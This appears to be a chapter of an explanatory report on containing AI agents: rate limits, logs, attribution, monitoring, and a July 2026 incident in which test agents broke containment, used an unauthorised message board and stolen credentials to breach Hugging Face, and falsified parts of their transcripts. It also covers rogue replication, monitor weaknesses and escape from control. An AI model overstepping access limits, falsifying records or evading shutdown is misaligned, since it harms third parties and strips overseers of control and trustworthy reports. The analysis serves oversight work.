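Sometimes the operator doesn't know which agent to stop. Suppose the complaints name the firm but not which of its five agents is cheating, and the marketplace needs an hour to find out. If the cheating agent takes $10 a minute from buyers, waiting would cost them $600. If the four honest agents earn $50 an hour each, suspending all five would cost the firm $200 in honest business. The marketplace should therefore suspend all five and restore the honest four an hour later. Waiting would cost less only if the honest agents earned more than $150 an hour each. This comparison counts a dollar stolen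 from a buyer as equal to a dollar of lost trade, and most people would give the buyer's dollar more weight.

A faster way to revoke access or shut down an agent can shorten only the time after somebody notices the problem. If five of the seller's six hours pass before enough buyers complain, the seller has already taken 300 payments, and even an instant decision and shutdown would prevent only the last 60.

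## How rate limits and logs work, and what they miss

Rate limits can reduce the harm an agent does in the hours before anyone complains about it. Operators can also keep logs, which give somebody a chance to notice the harm sooner and find out whose agent it was.

### The token bucket

Many online services limit requests with a method called the token bucket. Each account has a bucket that holds up to *B* tokens, and the service adds *r* tokens a second until the bucket is full. Each request uses one token. When the bucket is empty, the service refuses or delays further requests. These tokens are only a count and are unrelated to the signed tokens that agents use as credentials.

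An account starts any period with at most *B* tokens and gains at most *rt* more in *t* seconds, so the most requests it can make in that time is

*B* + *rt*.

With *B* = 60 and *r* = 1, an account that has been idle can make 60 requests at once and then one every second, for a total of 60 + 600 = 660 in ten minutes. The method suits agents because honest ones also work in bursts, for example when opening 20 suppliers' pages to compare prices.

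Someone with 100 accounts has 100 buckets and can make 66,000 requests in the same ten minutes. If the service knows that one person owns all 100, it can make them share a bucket, and the total falls back to 660. How well a rate limit works therefore depends on how well the service knows who owns which account. This is again the problem of names being easy to replace, since a new account comes with a full bucket as well as a clean reputation.

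The ordinary limit also counts every request the same, whatever it does. The cheating seller in the imaginary marketplace takes one payment a minute, a sixtieth of what this bucket allows. The marketplace could require more tokens for riskier actions. If the bucket held 600 tokens and taking a payment used all of them, no seller could take more than 37 payments in six hours, and the cheat's takings would drop from $3,600 to $370. This would slow honest sellers just as much, so a marketplace would probably impose it only on newcomers and relax it as they complete sales, and a patient cheat could wait until then.

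### Quotas and spending caps

According to its documentation, in late 2025 Anthropic used the token bucket and set limits for each customer organisation, with separate caps on how much text the model could read and write per minute. A new customer who bought $5 of credit could send 50 requests a minute, and one who had bought $400 could send 4,000. Eighty new accounts at $5 each would also have allowed 4,000 requests a minute for $400, so the price alone did not discourage customers from splitting their use across accounts. To prevent this, a provider has to look for signs of common ownership, such as a shared payment card or phone number.

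According to its documentation from the same period, OpenAI also capped monthly spending, at $100 for its lowest paid tier and $200,000 for its highest. To reach the top tier, a customer had to pay $1,000 and wait 30 days after the first payment. The waiting period is probably the better safeguard, because customers can't pay to shorten it.

Cloud companies set quotas on how many processors or AI chips an account can run at once. A customer who wants more has to ask, which gives the company a chance to find out why.

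Setting a budget often doesn't cap spending. In Google Cloud, a budget only sends alerts by default, according to the company's documentation. Alerts based on bills are good at catching slow overspending but poor at catching an agent that spends quickly, because billing data lags behind use. Amazon's budget figures update up to three times a day, usually 8 to 12 hours apart, according to its documentation. If an agent starts wasting $10 a minute just after an update, it could spend between $4,800 and $7,200 before the next one.

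### What each layer records

Every layer of the infrastructure produces its own logs. The retention periods below are the defaults the companies published in 2025, and many customers can change them.

| Layer | What the log usually contains | Who can read it | How long it lasts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace | Offers, messages, payments and complaints | The marketplace | The marketplace decides | Anything the agent does elsewhere |
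| Agent software and tools | Each tool call, with its inputs, result and time | The deploying firm and often its platform vendor; a tool's provider sees calls to that tool | The firm or vendor decides | Actions by programs that run outside the harness |
| Credentials | Sign-ins and newly issued tokens | The firm's administrators and the identity service | 7 or 30 days in Microsoft Entra, depending on the plan | What the agent did after signing in |
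| Model server | Requests, outputs, account and time | The model provider, within its privacy terms | Up to 30 days at OpenAI; some business customers can have their content excluded | Whether anything came of the output |
| Cloud account and network | Machines started, settings changed, and the addresses and volume of traffic | The customer, and the cloud company for its own systems | 90 days for Amazon's standard history of account changes | The content of encrypted messages |
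| Billing | Who paid, how much and when | The seller and its payment company | Usually years, for tax reasons | What the agent did with the service |

No single company has all of this. For example, the model provider may have the cheating seller's reasoning about whether to write the reports, which the marketplace never sees.

The gaps matter most when a victim takes a long time to notice. If a buyer finds out after 45 days that a report was invented, OpenAI will by default have deleted its copy of the agent's requests, but Amazon will still have its record of who started the machine. Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, the EU's AI Act will require logs from those systems to be kept for at least six months, but most shopping agents would not count as high-risk.

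### From an order number to a person

Suppose a buyer complains about an undelivered report and gives the marketplace the order number. The marketplace looks up which credential accepted the order and when, then uses its membership list to find the firm whose account holds that credential. The firm searches its own logs for the same minute and finds which of its five agents took the order, which model request came just before, and what instructions the agent had. If the firm won't help, the marketplace can go to the police or a court, which can ask the cloud and payment companies for the name of whoever pays the bills. Identifying the employee who set up the agent usually depends on the firm's own records.

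Any step in this chain can fail. If the five agents share a credential, the marketplace can't tell them apart. If two companies' clocks differ by a few minutes, matching their log entries on a busy site becomes guesswork. The firm may be a shell company with a prepaid card. If someone stole the credential, the trail leads to the victim of the theft.

Engineers reduce the guesswork by giving each task a trace identifier, a random number that every program involved copies into its own log. Searching for that number brings up all the log entries for the task, in sequence. A widely used web standard, Trace Context, defines how programs pass the number along. This works well inside one company, but other companies have no duty to keep the number, and an agent trying to avoid detection can leave it out.

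### Identifiers for agents

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes shared systems outside the agents to make their actions traceable. Identity binding would link an agent to a person or company that can be held legally responsible for it. Certification would attest to some property of the agent, such as a rule that it asks its user before spending money. An agent ID would distinguish each running agent from all others and could include the identity and certification information, so a victim who has only the ID could report the agent and someone could find its owner. The paper compares such systems to HTTPS, the protocol that lets a browser check which website it has reached. It is a research agenda and does not test a working system.

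*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build part of this from the standards that already let people log in to one website with an account from another. The agent would present a token identifying its user, a token identifying itself, and a delegation token in which the user states what the agent may do. A seller could check that the user had authorised a purchase of up to $500, and a court could later see whether the agent had exceeded that limit.

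These designs would help most in the ordinary case, where an owner has set up an agent carelessly and is willing to be found. They would help less with agents that use someone else's credentials. Services could refuse agents without an ID, as the AULA proposal recommends, but an agent that can pass for a human user would not need one.

### What the record gives away

Most of the people in a log have done nothing wrong. An agent with access to someone's email and bank account may copy medical letters, salaries and family quarrels into its requests, so the model provider's log can be more revealing than a search history. Keeping the log in case of a dispute exposes it to thieves and to anyone with legal authority to demand it. In May 2025 a US court hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted, including those of users who had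 no part in the case. The order remained in force until late September.

A firm can keep its logs private and still make them hard to falsify later. Each day it computes a hash of the log, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one letter, and sends only the hash to the marketplace. If a dispute arises, the firm hands over that day's log and the marketplace checks it against the hash. A match shows that nobody has changed the log since the firm sent the hash, though the log may have been false or incomplete from the start.

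To enforce rate limits, a service only needs to know whether two accounts have different owners. *Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an issuer, such as a government, give each person one credential. Its holder could use it to prove to a website that they are a person who has not already registered there, without revealing their name or letting two websites link their accounts. That would stop one person from using 100 accounts to multiply their rate limit at one service. But the credential would not help trace a fraud, because it hides the user's name, so a marketplace that wants to be able to sue dishonest users has to collect names as well.

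### Twenty percent and thirty minutes

Logs are useful only if someone reviews them, and agents produce far more than people can read. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes how the company uses AI to monitor agents in its research systems. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass suspicious cases to slower, more expensive automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destruction and attempts to defeat safeguards.

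At the time, OpenAI required this monitoring for all reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, and for all evaluations in which models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. For Astra, it required monitoring whenever the model used tools. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used computing equal to roughly 20 percent of the inference computing being monitored, though this varied widely by type of work. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI would not pass the cost on to customers and did not say what share of its computing it monitored. If it monitored a tenth of its computing, the monitoring would use computing equal to roughly 2 percent of the total.

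The same percentage would be a serious expense for a marketplace. If each of the 1,000 agents uses $10 of inference a day, monitoring them all would cost $2,000 a day. The monitoring would pay for itself only if it prevented a $3,600 fraud about every two days. The marketplace also couldn't buy this kind of monitoring on its own, because only the company that runs the model can inspect its internal activity.

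OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring finding a concern. For a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to rule out the alert or pause the activity. The two periods allow up to an hour, in which an agent acting once a second could take 3,600 actions. The Next Web says the run stops if staff can't clear the alert in time, but in OpenAI's description, staff pause it.

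Putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue is the right rule when alerts are usually correct, but it takes a lot of staff time when most are wrong. If a monitor watches the marketplace's 1,000 agents and wrongly flags 1 percent of the honest ones each day, it raises about ten false alarms a day, even when the one cheating agent is active. At half an hour each, staff would need five hours to clear them and would be tempted to rush. OpenAI's post gives no false-alarm rate.

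### The Hugging Face intrusion

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to see what the models could do. The agents were supposed to have no access to the internet or to each other. The times in the table below are in UTC and come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident, except for Hugging Face's own detection.

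| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server discloses confidential data to an agent, the first confirmed disclosure |
| 13 July | Agents are still reaching Hugging Face's source code |
| Week of 13 July | Hugging Face detects the intrusion and responds |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses it publicly |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the incident has affected OpenAI's data |
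| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI starts stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces the link publicly |

OpenAI got an alert eight days and seven hours after the first confirmed disclosure, and began stopping the runs five and a half hours later. Detection took 97 percent of the total time. By then the intrusion had been over for six days, so OpenAI, which ran the agents, did not end it.

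Hugging Face noticed the incident first, when an AI model sorting through its security data flagged a combination of unusual signals, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Staff then used AI agents to reconstruct events from more than 17,000 log entries in hours, a job that would usually have taken days. They had tried commercial models first, but the providers' safety filters, meant to prevent misuse, blocked the victim's investigation because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The open-weight model they used instead had no such filter, and running it on Hugging Face's own machines kept the credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

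METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the best count of the agents. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, sent two people to work at OpenAI with a third from Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised message board and about 700 of those took part in the attack. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, and the investigators could not find out why. Hugging Face's response and the end of those runs probably both helped stop the intrusion.

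A limit on each agent would have done little. The 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, or roughly 12 a day each, which would never empty a bucket that gains a token every second. Together they sent about 14,000 a day on a channel that should have carried none, so a limit or an alarm on the whole group would have been more likely to work.

### Whose agents were they?

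When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, it knew that an AI system was responsible but not which model powered it. Tracing the accounts would have pointed to the wrong people, because the agents had used other users' credentials. In an update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services in connection with the incident.

The two companies found the link on 20 July by comparing records. That day, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in, and its own evidence included the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. Neither company's logs had been enough on their own to establish the link.

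Better identifiers would have helped inside OpenAI. Its technical report says that many research jobs shared one credential for a software service, so OpenAI could not tell from the credential which agent had done what. OpenAI removed the credential from new jobs in early July. At Hugging Face, an agent ID would have made little difference, because agents using other people's accounts would have been unlikely to show their own IDs.

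The agents' own records may be unreliable. METR found small falsified passages in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors ultimately use. These statements can both be true if they refer to different records, but logs that agents cannot write to are safer evidence.

METR's review does not settle how well OpenAI responded. METR did not examine OpenAI's own investigation, so the account of which staff saw which warning comes from OpenAI. OpenAI also chose the period the review covered, 26 June to 13 July. METR had to leave much of the analysis of some 1,300 very long transcripts to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

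Identifying the company did not settle who was legally responsible. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, asked why the US authorities were not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law. He compared the incident to the Morris worm of 1988, a graduate student's experiment that spread across the early internet and led to his conviction under that law. The comparison is imperfect because Robert Morris released his program on purpose, while OpenAI meant to keep its agents contained. The appeals court in Morris's case required proof that he intended to enter other people's computers without permission, though not that he intended the damage. A civil negligence claim would depend on whether OpenAI took reasonable care, and the company's own record of earlier warnings would be the main evidence.

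OpenAI shut down the work in stages. It blocked the ExploitGym test entirely on 20 July and at first cut off all outbound network access for the affected research jobs. By 23 July it had reported that all work with that family of research models was shut down, and on 25 July it stopped all training and inference of the model mainly responsible and of models derived from it. On 29 July, ten days after the alert, it shut down one more version that it had since identified. Even an instant shutdown switch, such as the later Control Room, works only on models that the operator knows are running. According to the August post, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold. The two-week pause was partly a response to Astra's hacking ability.

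### Warnings that people saw

OpenAI had several chances to act before the July alert. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May a team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board or what it meant. The table uses that account and the technical report, and its last column is a judgement about what would have helped.

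| Date | What staff knew | What they did | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was using a message board and had reached the internet | The incident leaders in July did not know what it meant | A duty to report it to someone able to stop the runs |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run and its message board | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop | A rule to pause first |
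| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service | Staff took the service offline, fixed known flaws and resumed testing on 7 July | The earlier findings, and a stricter test for restarting |
| 8–13 July | Nothing that led to a response | The runs continued | Monitoring of what the agents were doing and planning |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity | Staff began stopping the runs five and a half hours later | A faster decision, though too late for Hugging Face |

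More monitoring would have helped most clearly between 8 and 13 July. OpenAI says its current system would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents often discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. But OpenAI made this estimate after studying the incident, and outsiders can't check how many harmless runs the same system would have flagged that week.

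Extra logs would have helped little with the alert of 27 June, because the tool worked. Two weeks before the intrusion, responders had traced the activity to the right test and knew that agents were using an improvised message board, but they let the run continue. If OpenAI's August rule had been in force and the alert had counted as top priority, they would have had to pause the run, since they could not have shown that the alert was false. The pause would have delayed an internal test.

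The warning from May is harder to assess, because the people who saw it may have had no reason to think it was important. One odd agent among many thousands looks like a fault in an experiment. The warning looked more serious alongside the June alert and the July compromise, but nobody responsible for stopping the tests had connected the three. OpenAI now plans to define which agent behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart.

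## When switching off is out of reach or too costly

During the July intrusion, OpenAI's agents used other people's accounts to get into Hugging Face, but every decision they made came from a model that OpenAI was running. OpenAI noticed late, but it could therefore stop them once it decided to. Other agents may run on machines controlled by no one willing to stop them, or do work that people can't safely interrupt. Some agents now help write and run the software that an operator would use to stop them.

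### Models that nobody can recall

A company that has published a model's weights can close accounts on its own service, but it can't shut down the copies that other people have downloaded. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer that publishes weights permanently loses the ability to monitor use, ban users and withdraw the model. Users can often remove the model's trained refusals too.

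The better the open models are, the less an agent loses when the big providers refuse it. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The lag may be slightly longer on hacking. AISI put it at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten in 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the leading open model in October. The two organisations used different tests, so these figures don't show that the gap is widening again.

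Results for a single model can also vary with the test. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, typically matches or trails two leading American models on standard benchmarks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by the British and American governments' testing institutes, found the model significantly worse at hacking than the newest closed models.

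A lag of four months would hardly matter to the cheating seller in the imaginary marketplace, because inventing a market report doesn't take the newest model. Switching to an open model might even save money. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the cheapest model also got less far. Open models can be good enough for more dangerous agents too. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per attack.

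Honest users also benefit from the permanence of open models, since no provider can withdraw a model that a firm runs itself. Hugging Face used an open model to help defend itself in July, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a safety organisation, calls that overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both may be right, but attackers can also use any model published for defenders.

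### Private machines and unwilling hosts

A free model still needs hardware to run. APXML's *GLM-5.3* and Spheron's *GLM-5.3 GPU Requirements* estimate the hardware needed for GLM-5.3, which has about 754 billion parameters. Compression, which stores each parameter less precisely, reduces the memory needed but lowers quality somewhat. Codersera (2026) describes a heavily compressed copy of the previous version, GLM-5.2.

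| Model | Hardware | Cost or speed |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3, uncompressed | 16 Nvidia H200 chips, according to APXML, or 8 of the newer B300, according to Spheron | About $82 an hour to rent the B300s |
| GLM-5.3, compressed | Chips with 411 gigabytes of memory in total | From $11.44 an hour |
| GLM-5.2, heavily compressed | A desktop computer with 256 gigabytes of memory | Three to nine word fragments a second |

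These estimates show the rough scale of the costs, though they come from companies with something to sell, and rental prices change quickly. The cheating seller takes in $600 an hour, so the uncompressed model would cost it about 14 percent of its revenue and the compressed one about 2 percent. One set of chips can also serve many agents at once. The desktop is much slower and would need one to three minutes for a decision that takes 500 word fragments, which is fast enough for one dishonest seller but not for a large group of agents. Smaller models need less hardware, and Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year.

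Somebody still operates these machines, but if the agent's owner also owns the computer, the operator is the person least likely to stop the agent. The police can seize the machine if they know where it is and have a court's permission, and a utility or internet company can disconnect the building. Either step takes far longer than closing an account.

Renting from a host that ignores complaints also makes an agent hard to switch off. CyberBunker, a data centre in a former military bunker in western Germany, hosted drug markets and other criminal sites. Hundreds of police officers raided it in September 2019 after a years-long investigation. A host in a country that won't cooperate may never face a raid. In February 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia imposed sanctions on Zservers, a Russian host used by ransomware gangs. Sanctions make it harder for customers to pay such a company,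 but they don't switch off its machines.

When switching an agent off is not a practical option, penalties that operators usually regard as weaker may be the only ones available. No cloud company or model provider can switch off an agent that runs on its owner's computer, but the agent still needs buyers, a payment account and a network connection. The marketplace can ban it, its bank can close the account, and other agents can refuse to deal with it. This supports the case for having agents enforce rules among themselves, at least for agents that earn money through trade. These penalties have less effect on an agent that only sends spam or attacks computers, because it needs much less from others.

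### Agents that could keep themselves running

An agent that could earn money, rent machines and copy itself onto them would not need an owner. METR called this danger "rogue replication" in a 2024 threat model, and saw no decisive barrier to such agents reaching large numbers once models were capable enough. Its argument was about future models, but researchers have since tested some of the skills involved.

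AISI's benchmark *RepliBench* has 86 tasks in 20 families and divides replication into obtaining resources, obtaining model weights, copying them to new machines and persisting there. The first five models tested succeeded at many of the tasks but struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that lasted. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers 11 of the 20 families. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, while by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. They were best at obtaining money and computing, and worst at copying themselves and keeping their access.

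AISI adds that models are "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions". The benchmark's tasks are simplified, and a real agent would have to complete several in a row undetected. AISI designed the benchmark mainly to show when a model can't replicate itself. A model that fails the component tasks probably can't, but one that passes them all might still fail in practice.

If an agent had to complete four stages and had an independent 60 percent chance of success at each, it would complete all four only about 13 percent of the time. But if it could try 20 times, it would have about a 94 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A low success rate is therefore reassuring only if failed attempts are likely to alert somebody. These numbers are illustrative, because AISI's 60 percent is an average over simplified tasks, not the success rate of each stage.

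Researchers have come closest to showing replication in laboratories. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a study in which researchers presented files to a model as its own code and weights, and the model copied them to new servers. It also says that current models can't reliably pass the identity checks for renting cloud computers. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that models have made working copies of themselves on the same machine but can't yet replicate onto outside infrastructure. AISI had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. The titles on AISI's blog up to 25 November 2026 don't mention a newer score, so the 60 percent probably understates what the latest models could do on the same tasks.

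If replication did succeed, the problem would be coordinating a shutdown. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that no party could enforce one across a self-sustaining population in the wild, although the agents' actions would remain attributable to the organisation that first deployed them. Each copy would still need a machine that somebody could turn off. But if hosts found and removed 90 percent of the copies every day, the population would hold steady if each survivor made nine more. Hosts would have to remove copies faster than the agents made them, and a few unwilling hosts could sustain the population.

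### Stopping everything at once

A government facing such a population might consider shutting down the systems that all the copies depend on. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, examines three ways to counter a rogue AI that has spread around the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat: an electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion, a global internet shutdown, and a specialised AI system to fight the rogue one. Vermeer chose options that one country could in principle carry out alone and quickly.

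According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), an electromagnetic pulse, an internet shutdown and an AI system sent to fight the rogue AI would all be unreliable, with very uncertain results and severe side effects. A pulse strong enough to damage data centres would also damage power grids and hospitals across a wide area. An internet shutdown would interrupt payments and emergency communications, and would need the cooperation of many independent networks. An AI system sent to fight another might also cause damage or escape control. These options would make sense only if the rogue AI threatened something even worse, and officials would have to judge that quickly.

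Governments would also have to identify what they were facing. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue agents. Working out who or what was responsible emerged as a key need. In July, OpenAI recognised its own agents only by comparing records with Hugging Face. If the agents had no owner, a government might have no operator's records to compare.

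### Attempts to extend the operators' reach

Measures less drastic than switching machines off would make it harder for an agent to find computers that nobody will shut down. Few of these measures had legal force at the beginning of 2026, and they were mostly designed to address worries about large training runs and exports to China.

| Measure | Use against a running agent | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
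| Identity checks on cloud customers | Puts a name to a rented machine and obstructs agents trying to rent one | The US Commerce Department proposed a rule for foreign customers in January 2024 but had not made it final two years later |
| Chip location checks | Helps show where an exported chip is | The Chip Security Act entered the US Congress in May 2025 and was still a bill in early 2026 |
| Export rules on remote access | Could stop foreign customers renting chips that they may not buy | The US House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026; it also needs the Senate's approval and the president's signature |
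| Compute Pause Button | Very little, since it limits training | A 2025 proposal with no legal force |

Identity checks have the best evidence behind them, because passing them was among the tasks models struggled with in *RepliBench*. They fail if the agent has stolen an identity, and the worst hosts would not do them. A rule that applied only to customers training very large models would not cover someone renting chips for $11 an hour.

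A location check uses the speed of light to work out the farthest a chip could be from a trusted server, which sends the chip a question and times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond and the signal has to go both ways, so a chip that answers within *t* milliseconds is at most 150*t* kilometres away. An answer within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres, which can be enough to rule out another continent but not to identify a building. The check doesn't show what the chip is running. Nvidia developed optional location software in 2025 but opposes building a remote off switch into its chips, arguing that hackers and hostile governments could use it too.

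American export rules mostly restrict the shipping of chips, so a foreign company that can't buy an advanced chip may be able to rent one over the internet. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that cloud companies might need a licence if they knew a customer was training a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to remote use more generally. The government would still have to decide which uses need a licence, and a small rental for one agent would be hard to distinguish from ordinary business.

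The most ambitious scheme is the Compute Pause Button, a worldwide system to stop training runs above a set amount of computing. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues proposed it in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025). It would combine restrictions built into hardware, records of who holds each chip, and legal limits on chip exports and production. They compare enforcement to a tax system, which withholds some money in advance and audits people afterwards. They acknowledge that some of the hardware isn't ready and don't assume that governments are willing.

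Their threshold would miss almost every agent. They mention 10^25 operations as one starting figure. Suppose a model uses 40 billion parameters for each word fragment, needs two operations per parameter and writes 50 fragments a second without pause. It would perform about 1.3 × 10^20 operations a year, so it would take nearly 80,000 years to reach the threshold.

One part of the scheme, offline licensing, could do more by letting a chip run only while it has a valid licence, which its holder must keep renewing. The licence would work much like an agent's short-lived credential, but for the machine. A chip in a private house or an uncooperative country would stop when its licence ran out, so the final sanction would reach almost every new chip. But whoever issued the licences could then stop any company or country that relied on those chips, which is what opponents of concentrated control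 fear. Existing chips, and new ones from manufacturers outside the scheme, would keep working without a licence.

None of these measures can recall an open model. The last chance to prevent copies from spreading is before release, when the developer can still decide not to publish. The White House has a voluntary scheme for reviewing the hacking abilities of some closed models, but The Next Web reports that it does not yet cover open ones.

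### When other people need the agent

An operator with full control of an agent's machines may still hesitate to stop it if other people rely on its work. AISI examined over 1,000 publicly listed connectors that give agents access to financial tools. From December 2024 to July 2025, a growing share of new ones let agents carry out transactions rather than only read data. The listings don't show how many banks use them. People can also come to depend on a system emotionally. During one outage at Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, hourly posts on its Reddit forum rose to more than 30 times the average. Many posts during such outages described anxiety, poor sleep or other signs of withdrawal.

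In the marketplace example, the cost of a shutdown rises quickly as it covers more agents. As before, the cheating seller takes $600 an hour from buyers and each honest agent earns $50 an hour.

| What the operator stops | Honest agents stopped | Honest earnings lost per hour | Lost in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cheating agent | None | $0 | $0 |
| The seller's firm | 4 | $200 | $4,800 |
| One model provider | About 332 | $16,600 | $398,400 |

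Stopping the agent prevents $600 of fraud an hour, or $14,400 a day. That justifies stopping the whole firm if the operator can't identify which agent is cheating, but it doesn't justify shutting down the provider. Shutting down the provider would be worthwhile only if at least 26 of its 333 agents were cheating. Those 26 would take $15,600 an hour, slightly more than the $15,350 an hour that the other 307 earn.

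Stopping even a single agent can be expensive. Suppose the seller also supplies prices to 60 other agents that can't trade without them. Stopping it would cost those agents $3,000 an hour, five times the loss from the fraud. In a hospital, stopping an agent might cause a missed dose or a delayed operation, and comparing earnings wouldn't be enough to decide whether to do it.

These costs weaken the threat of shutdown before anyone uses it. The threat deters an owner from cheating only if the chance of a shutdown, multiplied by the owner's loss from it, exceeds the gain. If a small firm would lose $20,000 and expects a 90 percent chance of a shutdown, the threat deters it from cheating for less than $18,000. A supplier whose agents order medicine for dozens of hospitals might lose $10 million, but if it thinks the operator would act only one time in a thousand, the threat deters it only from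 cheating for less than $10,000.

An owner therefore has an incentive to make its agents hard to replace. Large banks had a similar advantage before the 2008 financial crisis, because governments could not let them fail without hurting everyone else. The United States later required the largest banks to plan for their own orderly failure. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms to plan how they would leave technology suppliers that support critical or important functions. In another RAND paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues more broadly that resilience should be central to national AI strategy as agents become part of economic and social systems.

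Such preparation makes a shutdown less harmful, and so makes the threat of one more credible. A shutdown costs the 332 honest agents $16,600 in total if they can move to another model provider within an hour, but nearly $2.8 million if they need a week. Keeping a spare costs money too, and an agent built around one model may work badly with another. A hospital also needs staff who remember how to do the agent's job, and they are more likely to forget the longer the agent has done it.

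Dependence on an agent is much less of an obstacle to removing one of its permissions than to switching it off. A hospital may need its agent to keep ordering blood, but it does not need the agent to be able to send money to new recipients. The operator can credibly threaten to remove that permission even if it would never switch the agent off. Operators that build only a general off switch will find it hardest to use against the agents people depend on most.

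### Agents that run the off switch

A stop order also depends on the operator's software, and AI now writes and checks much of that software. The laboratories' published figures are self-reported and measure different things. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2025 that well over 30 percent of the code its engineers submitted involved accepting AI suggestions. In October 2025 OpenAI said that nearly all its engineers used its coding agent, Codex, and that Codex automatically reviewed almost every proposed change. That December, Anthropic published a survey of 132 of its engineers and researchers, who reported using Claude in about 60 percent of their work, though most said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of it.

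The true shares have probably risen since 2025. But no outsider has audited these figures, and each company sells the tools that the figures make look useful. The figures also don't show who writes the software that matters in an emergency. A program that withdraws credentials might be a few thousand lines among many millions, so even at a company where AI wrote half of all code, people could have written all of that program or none of it. Writing a program also doesn't give an agent control over it. An agent with an administrator's password is more dangerous, even if it wrote none of the code, than the agent that wrote the program but can't change it without a person's approval.

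Agents are more directly involved in detection and maintenance. OpenAI uses AI systems to watch its research agents, and uses agents to look for model servers that lack the Control Room check. If the monitor and the agent it watches run on the same model, both may make the same mistake, or the monitor may excuse behaviour that a person would have questioned. An independent monitor built on another company's model would reduce this risk, but it would give that company access to sensitive records.

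In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR investigated whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could escape their operators' control. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored them. METR defined a rogue deployment as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make them highly robust.

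Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* reports METR's conclusion that agents of that period could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation, or kept it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. This fits the events of July, when OpenAI's agents collaborated for weeks but the shutdown stopped them. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, so its conclusion may no longer hold for later models.

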